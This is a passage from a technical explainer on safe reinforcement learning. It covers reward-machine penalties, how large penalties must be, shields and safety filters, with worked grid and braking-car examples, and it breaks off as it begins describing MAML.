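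This agent received the true penalty for running a red light, but only after it got home. If a safeguard based the penalty on the detector's guesses, the agent could reverse without penalty. The 64% and 40% figures could therefore be too low for a learning agent, which may seek out situations where the detector fails. But learning can also reduce errors. In a task where a robot car had to touch a pillar of the right colour, the detector was least certain at the edge of the pillar's range, and the agent could avoid the problem by driving closer.

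Keeping probabilities solved the traffic light problem, since the agent learned to face the light and wait for green. The method that worked on every task trained a network to estimate the memory state directly from everything the agent had observed. It did almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. But the network learns the states of one particular machine, so a new rule requires a new network. Outside the mining example, training also took 2,000 correctly labelled episodes per task. *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Constraints for Partially-Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) instead pairs the machine with the agent's beliefs about the environment. There are infinitely many such pairs, because beliefs are probabilities that can take any value from 0 to 1.

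### A correct rule with unreliable detectors

Parac and colleagues tested how much a correct hand-written state machine helps when labels are unreliable. In one task, an agent had to fetch coffee and take it to an office while avoiding decorations. They replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, and scored each by F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The mail classifier averaged 0.95, but the decoration classifier averaged only 0.59, the lowest of the eight. Even with the correct machine, the agent didn't learn to do the task well.

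A correct machine also isn't always the best one for noisy labels. When Parac and colleagues made all the relevant sensors noisy, a small false probability of having finished the task built up at every step. Their program ended the episode once the machine had probably reached a final state, so some episodes stopped too early. A machine learned from the noisy data did better than the hand-written one because this false probability built up more slowly. But in a task that required visiting a series of places, with detections that were right 80% of the time, agents that had to learn the machine did well only with up to three places. Their performance started to fall at four and dropped sharply at five.

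Sometimes no state machine can make up for uninformative labels. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) gives an example in which the detected labels don't contain enough information to reproduce the intended reward. Similarly, if a detector gives lava and orange carpet the same label, no rule written with that label can forbid one and allow the other.

Where the labels come from therefore affects how independent the safeguard is of the agent. A game can read them from its own code, which works for any agent. A robot may have to rely on its own camera, and the agent controls where that camera points. *Jaxolotl* mentions work from 2026 that trains the detector together with the policy, which would tie the detector to one agent's training.

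A general-purpose vision model could keep the two separate. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o images of the traffic light grid and asked for the colour of the square the car was on. Without training on the task, GPT-4o was nearly as useful as a detector they had trained for it. It would be easier to reuse with other agents and rules, but it still couldn't detect the light when the car was reversing.

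## Enforcing the rule through the reward

The state machine only records violations. To change how the agent behaves, Omi and colleagues use the machine's output to set the reward. If the machine is in a violation state after a move, the agent receives a fixed penalty, r_N. Otherwise it receives the task's own reward, r_M. Any agent that learns from rewards can use this signal.

Because the penalty replaces the task reward and the machine can't leave a violation state, the agent earns nothing from the task for the rest of the episode after a violation. On the six-square grid, when lava gave a reward of −0.1 and the agent could still collect its reward of 1 at Goal, the shortcut was worth 0.8, more than the detour's 0.729. Under a "no lava" safeguard with the same penalty, the agent receives −0.1 in the lava and another −0.1 at Goal, so the shortcut is worth −0.19, while the detour's value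 is unchanged.

### The claim that any penalty will do

In Theorem 15, Omi and colleagues state that if some policy can reach a desired state without violating the rule, then for any r_N below r_M, an optimal policy also maximises the probability of never violating the rule. If that were right, designers would never have to tune the penalty.

The proof has three steps:

1. Let p be the probability that a policy keeps to the rule. The policy's value is p times its average return when it keeps to the rule, plus (1 − p) times its average return when it doesn't.
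2. Replace the first average with r_M/(1 − γ), which is the discounted total of receiving r_M on every move forever. Replace the second with r_N/(1 − γ).
3. The value is now r_N/(1 − γ) + p(r_M − r_N)/(1 − γ). Since r_M is larger than r_N, a higher p always means a higher value.

The second step isn't valid in general. It treats the task reward as a constant, although policies usually earn different amounts. It also treats a path that breaks the rule as penalised from the first move, although the agent collects task rewards until the violation.

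Here is a counterexample with a discount factor of 0.9. An agent can dig on solid ground for a reward of 0.1 per move forever, which is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Or it can step onto a ledge and dig there for a reward of 1 per move. The agent can't get off the ledge, and after five rewarded moves the sixth drops it into forbidden lava. From then on it receives a penalty of −0.1 on every move. The five rewarded moves are worth 4.10 and the penalties −0.59, so the ledge is worth about 3.5.

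The penalty is below every task reward and a perfectly safe policy exists, as the theorem requires. The optimal policy still takes the ledge and violates the rule every time.

The theorem does hold in a narrower case, where the task gives the same reward for every move and some policy is certain to stay safe. A violation can then only lower the return. But with a constant task reward, the agent has nothing to learn except the safety rule.

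### How large the penalty has to be

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) derived a penalty that is large enough in any environment without randomness. They call a state irrecoverable if it isn't yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car too close to a pedestrian and going too fast to stop in time.

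Let H be the largest number of moves it can take to get from an irrecoverable state to the violation. Let r_max and r_min be the highest and lowest task rewards for a single move, and let C be the size of the penalty, so that r_N = −C. An agent that makes a fatal move earns at most r_max on each of H moves, and then −C forever. An agent that makes a safe move can stay safe from then on, and earns at least r_min per move. After multiplying both values by (1 − γ), the safe move is certain to be better if

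r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min

which rearranges to

C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

Once the agent is on the ledge, the violation is five moves away, so H is 5. The condition is C > 0.9/0.59 − 1, or about 0.524. The values of the two paths agree with this:

| Penalty per move | Value of the ledge | Value of solid ground | Optimal choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.50 | 1 | Ledge |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1 | Ledge |
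| 0.55 | 0.85 | 1 | Solid ground |
| 1 | −1.81 | 1 | Solid ground |

In this example, the condition gives the exact penalty at which the ledge and solid ground yield equal returns, because the agent receives the maximum reward on the ledge until the violation and the minimum reward on solid ground forever. In most environments, a smaller penalty would also work.

The calculation uses Omi and colleagues' timing, in which the first penalty comes with the move that breaks the rule. Thomas and colleagues apply it one move later, so their exponent should be H + 1, and their published proof is one move short. This error matters little if the designer chooses a generously large H.

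Thomas and colleagues' algorithm takes r_max and r_min from the rewards it has seen so far and recalculates C as training goes on, but the designer has to choose H, which depends on the environment's dynamics. For the car, H can't be more than the time the car needs to brake to a stop. The designer has to judge how long a disaster can take to unfold, but doesn't have to list the irrecoverable states.

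The formula also contains the discount factor, which is often a setting of the learning algorithm. Suppose the ledge took 50 moves to fall instead of five. The penalty per move would have to be about 0.49 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 174 for an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, so a penalty of 1 would be enough for the first agent but far too small for the second. The safeguard can send its reward to any agent, but whether that reward makes safe behaviour optimal depends on how much the agent discounts the future.

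### Environments with randomness

When moves can go wrong by chance, discounting causes a problem that no penalty can solve. The slippery version of the six-square grid is an example. Entering the lava now ends the episode with a single penalty, there is no time limit, and the discount factor is 0.9.

An agent on square A can cross to Goal through B and C. B is next to the lava, and an agent taking this route ends up in the lava about 1.3% of the time. It could instead stay on A by pushing against the wall, but sooner or later it would slip onto Start or B, which both touch the lava. If it returns to A whenever it slips onto Start and continues to Goal whenever it slips onto B, it ends up in the lava about 2.6% of the time.

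Crossing is therefore the safer policy. But staying on A postpones the danger, and discounting shrinks later penalties. Once the penalty is above about 77, staying on A has the higher value, and raising the penalty further widens the gap. A designer who responded to accidents by increasing the penalty would double the agent's risk.

The proof of Theorem 15 also wrongly assumes that a violation on the hundredth move reduces the return as much as one on the first. With discounting, a very large penalty leads the agent to postpone violations, which doesn't always make them less likely.

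In 2023, Geraud Nangue Tasse and four colleagues proposed the Minmax penalty for random environments. In their code repository, *rosarl* (account geraudnt), they describe it as a strict upper bound on the reward for unsafe states, below which the optimal policy minimises the probability of reaching those states. Their analysis avoids the discounting problem by adding up rewards without a discount, and it assumes that every episode eventually ends. Reaching an unsafe state ends the episode.

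Two properties of the environment determine the bound. The diameter, D, is the longest time that an episode can be expected to last under any policy that eventually finishes. The controllability, written here as K, is the smallest non-zero difference between two policies in their probability of ending in an unsafe state. The penalty must be larger than

(r_max − r_min) × D / K

where the range from r_min to r_max includes 0. The reasoning is a comparison of the most an agent can gain from danger with the least it can lose. A riskier policy can earn at most (r_max − r_min) × D more from the task than a safer one. It is also at least K more likely to receive the penalty. If K times the penalty is larger than the greatest possible gain, taking the risk never pays.

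For example, suppose a chain of squares has two routes from the start. The quick route takes one move and ends in lava 20% of the time, while the careful route takes ten moves and ends in lava 10% of the time. Every move earns a reward of −1 except the last, which earns 0 at the goal or the penalty in the lava. D is 10, K is 0.1, and the rewards range from −1 to 0, so the formula gives 1 × 10/0.1 = 100.

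The actual break-even point is a little lower. With a penalty of P, the quick route is worth −0.2P and the careful route −9 − 0.1P, so the careful route is better when P is above 90. If the careful route ended in lava 19% of the time, K would be 0.01, the formula would give 1,000, and the break-even point would be 900. The less control the agent has over its own safety, the larger the penalty must be to make caution worthwhile. In an environment with no randomness, a policy that always acts the same way in the same state either fails or doesn't, so K is 1.

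### Setting the penalty automatically

A designer rarely knows D or K, and calculating them requires transition probabilities, which the agent is not supposed to need. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates a penalty from the agent's experience. The agent tracks the highest and lowest values it has estimated for any state, and the penalty for an unsafe move is the difference between them. The method adds no settings for the designer to tune.

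The ledge shows why this might work. Suppose the fall now ends the episode with a single penalty. A penalty of 0.524 on every move forever is worth the same as a single one of 5.24, so that is the new break-even point. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the agent's estimates settle before each change in the penalty:

| Round | Penalty | Value of the ledge | Agent's choice | Highest and lowest values so far |
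| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 4.10 | Ledge | 4.10 and 0 |
| 2 | 4.10 | 1.68 | Ledge | 4.10 and −4.10 |
| 3 | 8.19 | −0.74 | Solid ground | No further change |

The last state before the fall has the lowest value, since the agent can expect only the penalty there. Each increase in the penalty lowers that value, which increases the penalty again. The penalty stops growing when the agent no longer visits the ledge. If random exploration keeps taking the agent there, the penalty can keep growing under the rule as stated.

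Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that the method works with any base learning algorithm because it changes only the rewards. But it needs value estimates, which some agents don't keep. In that case, a safeguard could learn its own estimates from the states and rewards that pass through it. For the 2023 version, geraudnt supplies code for three simulated robots and a modified form of TRPO, the algorithm that Abel and colleagues used in Catcher.

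In the 2023 experiments, TRPO with the learned penalty was much less likely to crash a simulated robot than ordinary TRPO, TRPO with an adjustable penalty, or Constrained Policy Optimization. The robot still learned to reach its goal, but its return was lower. The 2026 version also produced safe policies in high-dimensional continuous control tasks. Both results concern the policies that agents eventually learn. The penalty may be far too small when the first violations happen, because it starts from the agent's early estimates, which are a poor guide to the real stakes.

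### The cost of a penalty that is too large

Large penalties make learning harder, so the formulas are useful even in a deterministic environment, where a designer who cared only about the final policy could ignore them and choose an enormous penalty. In one of the 2023 experiments, the researchers varied the penalty from 0 to 5 in a grid with lava. Agents with small penalties learned unsafe policies, and agents with large ones took longer to settle on a policy.

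A Q-learner on the slippery grid shows one reason. Early in training, when its estimates are all 0, it correctly chooses east from B but slips into the lava. With a penalty of 100 and a learning rate of 0.5, its estimate for "east from B" falls to −50. While the estimates for C are still 0, each later success only halves this estimate, which therefore needs six successes to rise above −1. An agent that prefers moves with high estimates will seldom choose this one. With a penalty of 1, the estimate would have fallen only to −0.5.

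Heavy penalties for early violations can stop an agent from ever finding a good policy. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) point out that such penalties can trap agents in local optima, policies that no small change improves. The agents then avoid risky parts of the environment that would have yielded high rewards. Mani and colleagues add safety information to the state the agent observes. In their tests, this improved task performance and reduced violations during training.

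Large penalties also cause problems for neural networks. Many learning algorithms train a value network to minimise its squared error, so an error of 1,000 counts a million times as much as an error of 1. The errors from a few violations can then outweigh all the errors from the task itself.

Researchers who use a fixed penalty often have to guess its size. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 from their reward whenever they leave the safe region. For a simulated quadrotor drone, the penalised agent began with a policy that had already learned to follow a flight path without any penalty, to avoid poor exploration at the start. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real drone would have no protection during the first stage of training.

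### Violations during training

A larger penalty can still reduce violations during training. Omi and colleagues varied the penalty's size in ViZDoom, a test environment based on the shooter game Doom, and counted violations over 10 runs. The agent committed significantly fewer violations during training when the penalty was larger. Whatever the penalty, the final policies earned the same expected reward as those from other methods.

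A likely explanation for this result is that a larger penalty makes the agent less prone to repeating a mistake. The size of this effect depends on how the agent explores. Theorem 15 doesn't explain the result, because it covers only the optimal policy and not how the agent finds it.

Suppose a Q-learner at Start has four moves to choose from, with every estimate at 0, and has just entered the lava for the first time. Its learning rate is 0.5. One common way to explore, Boltzmann exploration, chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^Q, where Q is the estimate for that move. Another, called epsilon-greedy, takes a move with the highest estimate most of the time and a completely random one in, say, 10% of cases. These are the chances that the agent heads into the lava:

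| Type of exploration | First visit to Start | After a penalty of 1 | After a penalty of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann | 25% | 17% | 0.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy | 25% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The larger penalty makes a second violation about 75 times less likely for the Boltzmann agent. It makes no difference for the epsilon-greedy agent, because even a small penalty lowers the move's estimated value below the others', and the agent's random choices don't depend on the estimates. The same safeguard and penalty can therefore prevent many repeated violations by one agent and none by another. The ViZDoom experiment used only one learning algorithm, a fast variant of PPO, so its result doesn't show how other agents would respond.

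The size of the penalty does not affect the first column, because the agent learns about the penalty only by receiving it. Lim and colleagues note that even a safety critic needs examples of some unsafe moves before it can estimate the risk of other moves.

The state machine can provide part of the information the agent is missing. Omi and colleagues observe that once the violation states are known, the agent can identify in advance which labels would break the rule. But it still can't identify which moves lead to those labels.

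Thomas and colleagues try to supply that knowledge with a learned dynamics model. Their agent predicts the results of its actions up to ten moves ahead and receives the penalty for predicted violations, so it can learn to avoid a fall it has never had. They prove that this keeps the agent safe under two main conditions. For each action, the model must give a set of possible next states that always includes the real one. The agent must also have an action that looks good enough even if the worst of those states occurs.

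The working algorithm is less strict. It averages the predictions of several models, because planning for the worst prediction made the agent too cautious to explore. It also collects its first data with random actions, before it has a model. On four simulated robots, it achieved competitive returns with fewer violations than several methods that don't learn a model, but the agent still had accidents. To prevent even the first accident, a safeguard has to stop the unsafe action before it reaches the environment.

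## Enforcing the rule by blocking actions

A safety filter is a safeguard that replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out. On the six-square grid without slipping, the filter only has to block two moves until the agent has a bridge: east from Start and south from B. It can wait until the agent is about to enter the lava, because another move is always available. In many environments, the last chance to avoid a violation comes earlier.

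### The braking car

A car is moving at a speed of 3 toward a wall 6 cells away. At each step it can raise its speed by 1, hold it, or lower it by 1, but its speed can't fall below 0. It then moves as many cells as its new speed, and it crashes if it reaches the wall's cell.

A filter that looks only one step ahead would allow all three choices, because none of them reaches the wall on the next move:

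| Choice | After the move | If the car then brakes as hard as it can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerate | 2 cells from the wall, speed 4 | It crashes on the next move |
| Hold speed | 3 cells from the wall, speed 3 | It moves 2 cells, then crashes |
| Brake | 4 cells from the wall, speed 2 | It moves 1 cell, then stops |

The car can avoid the wall only by braking. If it brakes at every step from speed v, it moves v − 1 cells, then v − 2, and so on down to 1, for a total of v(v − 1)/2. The wall must be farther away than that, which means more than 3 cells at speed 3 and more than 45 at speed 10. The filter should therefore allow an action only if, after the move, the car's distance to the wall is still greater than the stopping distance at its new speed.

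This condition doesn't mention the agent, so the same filter works whether a table, a neural network or a person chooses the actions. But the filter does require accurate information about the environment, including the strength of the brakes. If rain makes them weaker than the value used in the formula, the filter will allow moves that end in a crash.

### From a rule to a shield

Most rules and environments don't reduce to a single formula. For these, a program can compute a shield from the rule and a model of the environment. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted this idea to learning agents. Their method has five steps:

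1. Software translates a rule in temporal logic into a state machine.
2. A person supplies a model of the environment, also as a state machine, which specifies what labels can follow each action. The model can leave out probabilities and anything irrelevant to the rule, but it must allow for everything the real environment can do.
3. A program combines the two machines into a game between the agent and an opponent who controls the environment. Each position in the game pairs a memory state of the rule with a state of the model. The agent loses if it ever breaks the rule.
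4. The program solves the game backwards. It marks the positions in which the agent has already broken the rule. It then marks every position from which the opponent can force the agent into a marked one, and repeats this until nothing changes. From any unmarked position, the agent can stay safe forever.
5. While the agent is running, the shield keeps track of the current position and blocks any action that could lead to a marked one.

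For the car, the first round of step 4 marks the states in which the car hits the wall on the next move even if it brakes. At speed 3, these are the states 2 cells or less from the wall. The next round adds the state 3 cells away, because braking there leaves the car 1 cell from the wall at speed 2, a state the program has already marked. Further rounds add nothing at speed 3, so the car needs more than 3 cells, which matches the formula.

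The opponent matters when the environment is uncertain. Suppose wet patches on the road can carry a moving car one cell further than its speed on any move. Stopping from speed 3 can then take 3 + 2 = 5 cells instead of 3. The shield requires more than 5 cells however rare the wet patches are, because the opponent can always choose the worst case.

Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank with a valve. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out each second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each setting for at least three seconds. The combined game has 602 positions. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. It also prevents the valve from closing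 when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3. The program derived both thresholds from the rule and the model.

The guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If the environment does something the model excludes, the game counts as a win for the agent, so the shield isn't designed to handle such events. A leak of 2 litres per second could empty the tank while the shield still allowed the valve to close.

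Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, given the model. Whenever the shield blocks an action, some environment that fits the model would make that action unsafe. A vaguer model fits more environments, so the shield blocks more actions.

The model can still be much simpler than the environment. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, and it must not surface without divers on board unless its oxygen is low. The agent learned from screen images, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of divers, which it read from the game's simulator. The agent never broke either rule, and it scored as well as an agent without a shield.

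### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield lists the allowed actions before the agent chooses, so the agent never wastes a turn on an unsafe one. A post-shield corrects the agent's choice afterwards, and it works even if the agent has finished learning and follows a fixed policy.

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to train an agent when a post-shield replaces its proposed action. The agent can receive a penalty for the proposed action, as in Abel and colleagues' action pruning, or it can credit that action with the reward from the replacement. Suppose the car's agent proposes accelerating when it is 6 cells from the wall, and the shield brakes instead. If the agent credits accelerating with the reward for braking, it has no reason to stop proposing to accelerate. Penalties discourage such proposals but may not eliminate them from the final policy. With either method, the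 shield has to stay on after training, and agents can come to rely on it.

Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield carries out the first safe one. The agent can then learn about several actions per step. They tested this on a 15 × 9 grid where a robot had to avoid walls and a moving opponent. Among the shielded agents, only the one that ranked three actions and wasn't penalized for blocked actions found the best route. Those that proposed one action at a time or were penalized learned worse routes.

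### Why a perfect filter doesn't lower the return

Blocking actions takes options away from the agent, so it might seem certain to reduce performance. In 2025, Oh and colleagues proved that it doesn't have to, as long as the comparison is with the best safe policy and the filter is perfect. A perfect filter meets two conditions:

- Whatever action the agent proposes, the filter outputs a safe one.
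- If the proposed action is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the largest set of states from which the agent can avoid failure forever. For the car, these are the states where the distance is greater than v(v − 1)/2.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and that every episode starts inside the safe set. The filter, the transition probabilities and the rewards must not change over time, and the rewards must have an upper and a lower limit. There are also some technical conditions for continuous environments. Under these assumptions, three things follow:

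1. Training is safe. The agent never leaves the safe set, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. Convergence carries over. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter in place.
3. The best filtered policy equals the best safe policy. If the agent learns an optimal policy with the filter on, and the same filter stays on afterwards, it earns as much as the best policy that never risks failure.

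The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. Let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a in state s. The agent then receives the reward and next state that φ(s, a) produces. It therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process with different transition probabilities and rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply if their usual conditions hold, such as enough exploration. Tabular Q-learning has such a proof, but many neural-network agents have no convergence guarantee even without a filter.

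For the claim about returns, compare the best choice in each state with and without the filter. If V is the value of the next state, then

max over all a of E[r(s, φ(s, a)) + γV(s′)] = max over safe a of E[r(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The two sides are equal because the filter can produce every safe action and no others. Suppose the car is 7 cells from the wall at speed 3. Holding speed leaves it 4 cells away at speed 3, which is safe. Accelerating leaves it 3 cells away at speed 4, which isn't, so the filter brakes instead. Proposals to brake, hold and accelerate therefore result in braking, holding and braking. The best result is the better of braking and holding, which are the only safe actions. Because this is true in every state, the optimal values are the same too.

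Penalizing blocked proposals wouldn't change this result, since an optimal agent can avoid the penalties by proposing the safe action directly. If the shield Alshiekh and colleagues used was perfect, the worse routes they saw with penalties must therefore come from how the agents learned.

The rule itself can still reduce the agent's reward. On the six-square grid with a lava penalty of only 0.1, the shortcut through the lava earns more reward than the detour, but a perfect filter against lava blocks it.

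### The test in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated car with two driven wheels in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. The car had two tasks. In Goal, it drives to a fixed point without hitting four pillars or the surrounding wall. In Circle, it follows a circle as fast as possible without crossing the wall. They trained the agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and ran every method with five random seeds.

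They compared two filters. Both used a fallback policy that had learned to avoid failure, but they decided differently when to switch to it:

- The value-based filter used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the agent's proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It allowed the action only if the simulated car came to a stop without a violation.

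The car had no violations during training on either task with the rollout-based filter. It had some with the value-based filter because the network made mistakes, but fewer than with ordinary SAC or Constrained Policy Optimization.

The filters didn't reduce performance. On Goal, the filtered agents' returns matched those of ordinary SAC, while Constrained Policy Optimization was far behind after the same 100,000 steps and needed much longer to catch up. On Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned fastest and ended with the highest return. A filter can't give an agent access to better policies, so this advantage must come from easier learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that driving fast near the wall leads to many crashes in ordinary training, and that the filter kept the agent's experience focused on useful driving.

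The zero-violation result covers only the training of the Goal agent, which took 100,000 steps, and the Circle agent, which took 150,000. Oh and colleagues trained the fallback policy for 2 million steps and did not count violations during that training. The rollout-based filter also needs a simulator that predicts the car's movements accurately. But they point out that one filter can serve any number of tasks, provided the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same.

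### Filters that aren't perfect

Neither of these filters was perfect. The rollout-based filter was too cautious in principle, because it blocked any action after which its own fallback policy couldn't stop the car, even if a better driver could have. The value-based filter let some unsafe actions through. The argument that treats the filter as part of the environment shows which of the three claims survive:

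| Filter | Is training safe? | Does convergence carry over? | Return of the best filtered policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | Yes | Yes | Equal to that of the best safe policy |
| Too cautious, but never lets an unsafe action through | Yes | Yes | Equal to that of the best policy the filter allows, which may be lower |
| Lets some unsafe actions through | No | Yes | Could be higher or lower than that of the best safe policy |

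The wet-road shield is too cautious on a dry road. At 7 cells and speed 3, the car could safely hold its speed, but the shield makes it brake. The agent will learn to drive as well as it can under this restriction, but it will always be slower than necessary.

A filter that misses some unsafe actions is more worrying, because the agent may learn to use the gaps. If one of those actions brings more reward than the alternatives, an optimal policy will take it, so training that converges may still produce an unsafe agent.

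Convergence carries over in all three cases only because the filter stays the same during training. If someone keeps improving it, the environment changes from the agent's point of view, and the theorem no longer applies.

### When no action is completely safe

On the slippery six-square grid, only the Goal square is completely safe. Step 4 of the shield computation would mark every other square, and a classical shield would have to block every action.

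Probabilistic shields allow some risk. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the risk of an action is the probability that the agent will break the rule if it takes that action and then always acts as safely as possible. The shield allows an action if its risk is below a threshold that the user chooses. If every action's risk is above the threshold, the shield allows only the least risky action.

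Small risks add up over an episode, so a threshold on each action doesn't limit the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, studied shields that limit the total risk instead. They proved that no such shield can both enforce the limit on every agent and avoid interfering with agents that already respect it, the two properties that make classical shields attractive.

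In an example like the one in their proof, a coin flip sends the agent into a left or a right room, each with a safe door and a deadly door, and the limit on the risk of death is 50%. An agent that would take the deadly door only on the left is within the limit, and so is an agent that would take it only on the right. A shield that never interferes with either of them has to allow both deadly doors, but then an agent that always chooses the deadly door is certain to die. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it observes only what the agent does in one room, not what it would have done in the other.

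Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that always enforce the limit and allow as much as they can within it. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then checks other choices one at a time and permits each only if the most dangerous policy it would then allow is still within the limit. In the two-room example, it might permit the deadly door on the left and would then have to block the one on the right. The order matters because choices permitted early leave less of the allowed risk for later ones.

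They tested several shields on a model of a battery-powered device that serves requests, using an agent that ignored safety. These are the results with a limit of 5% on the total risk:

| Shield | Probability of failure | Share of actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.9% | 100% |
| Classical | 0% | 77% |
| Threshold on each action | 47.9% | 100% |
| Heck and colleagues' shield, built from recorded behaviour | 5.0% | 85% |

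The threshold on each action had no effect here, even though the agent failed almost half the time. On a small slippery corridor, the classical shield was instead too strict, allowing only 2% of another such agent's actions. With a limit of 20%, Heck and colleagues' shield allowed 97% of them and kept the probability of failure at 12.5%.

These shields can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If a shield could grow during an episode, it might let the agent through the deadly door on the left whenever it was in the left room, and through the one on the right whenever it was in the right room. Each decision would look acceptable, but the agent would die every time.

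All of this requires the transition probabilities of the environment, or at least of the part that matters for safety, whereas a classical shield requires only the set of possible outcomes.

### How long a shield takes to compute

Alshiekh and colleagues' shields took 2 seconds or less to compute, but their models were small. Scaling up is difficult because the number of states multiplies with each quantity the model tracks. The braking car needs a separate state for every combination of distance and speed, and a rule about acceleration would need still more information.

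Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, computed shields for a car near a wall with limits on speed, acceleration and jerk, which is how abruptly the acceleration changes. Their model stores only the car's position, so these three quantities have to be calculated from its recent positions. On a grid of about 40 × 40 cells, the simplest method considered every possible short sequence of positions and took 39.7 seconds and 2,420 MB of memory. A staged method took 1.37 seconds and 219 MB. It first finds the positions from which the car can avoid the wall, then adds one limit at a time, skipping everything it has already ruled out.

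On a grid of about 540 × 120 cells with one more limit, the staged method took 24.3 seconds, and the others didn't finish within a minute. When Cano and colleagues let the car go faster and loosened some of the limits, no method finished within a minute.

Another solution is to compute risks only for the agent's next decision. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a two-player version of the video game Snake, in which each snake has to avoid the other and its own body. A snake can change direction only at crossings. While it travels along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each option at the next crossing, looking a fixed number of steps ahead.

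In tests of online shielding, looking up to 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. An earlier shield for a similar game looked only 10 steps ahead and took about 6 hours to compute because it covered every situation in advance. But the time for online shielding grows exponentially with the number of steps, and near 30 steps it averaged more than 10 seconds. The agent has to be able to wait at a crossing if the shield isn't ready.

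A shield checking 15 steps ahead was enough to prevent all collisions while one Q-learning agent trained. With the shield still on, that agent then won 96 of 100 games, while an agent that trained and played without a shield won 54.

A shield can still miss danger if it checks too few moves ahead. If the braking car holds its speed when it is 6 cells away, it crashes on the third move even with the best braking afterwards. A shield that checks two moves ahead would block accelerating but allow holding. At higher speeds it has to check further ahead, because the car takes longer to stop. As with Thomas and colleagues' penalty, the designer has to choose the number of moves.

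Könighofer and colleagues also describe a threshold that adapts to the situation. The shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest available action and might, for example, allow actions with up to twice the lowest risk. This always leaves the agent at least one action. But if one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any.

These figures come from different computers and problems, so they give only a rough idea of scale:

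| Shield | Size of the problem | Time to compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, water tank | 602 game positions | Under 1 second |
| Alshiekh and colleagues, robot avoiding walls and bombs | 9 × 9 grid | 2 seconds |
| Cano and colleagues, staged method | About 540 × 120 cells, four limits | 24.3 seconds |
| Könighofer and colleagues, Snake | 17 steps ahead | Under 1 second per decision |

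Heck and colleagues' models had up to 87,000 states. The initial calculations took less than a second, and the slowest shield handled about 700 actions per second. The shields that grow from experience used up to about 430 MB of memory, while a classical shield used at most about 10 MB.

### Easier tools

Shields have also been hard to use. Until recently, someone who had written a model for a shield also had to run a separate program and write code to connect its output to the agent. Pranger and Könighofer's 2026 library reduces this to a few lines of Python, which most researchers in the field already use. The program calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and a wrapper around the environment then applies the shield.

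The user normally still has to write the model. Pranger and Könighofer also released MiniGridSafe to remove that step for simple cases. It is a set of grid environments with slippery tiles and moving adversaries. The software generates the model from the environment's definition, so the two always match.

In one of these environments, the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10% chance of slipping. Shielded agents with risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1% learned to reach the goal early in training and seldom fell in. An unshielded agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training. In another environment, the agent had to get past a patrolling adversary. The shield assumed the adversary would always make the worst possible move for the agent, and the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal. The unshielded agent never learned to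 avoid the adversary reliably.

The library stores every state of the model separately, which limits it to small environments. It also can only generate a model if someone has described the environment in code. Researchers are trying to estimate shields from data instead, as in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026), but even that method needs an initial shield. Alshiekh and colleagues consider some model of the environment unavoidable, because without one a shield can't determine which actions are unsafe in a given state.

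## What meta-learning adds to safety, and what it does not

An agent that keeps facing new tasks may need a new shield for each one, or may have to violate safety constraints again to learn what to avoid. Meta-learning can move most of these mistakes to practice tasks, but the agent still needs a few episodes on each real task, and those may be unsafe.

### How MAML works

Let θ stand for a network's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its loss on task i, which measures how badly it does. To find a starting point that adapts quickly, MAML, the algorithm of Finn and colleagues, repeats two steps:

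1. The inner step: for each task in a random batch, compute the parameters after an ordinary gradient update, θᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).
2. The outer step: add up the losses of the adapted parameters and move the starting point in the direction that lowers the total, θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θᵢ).

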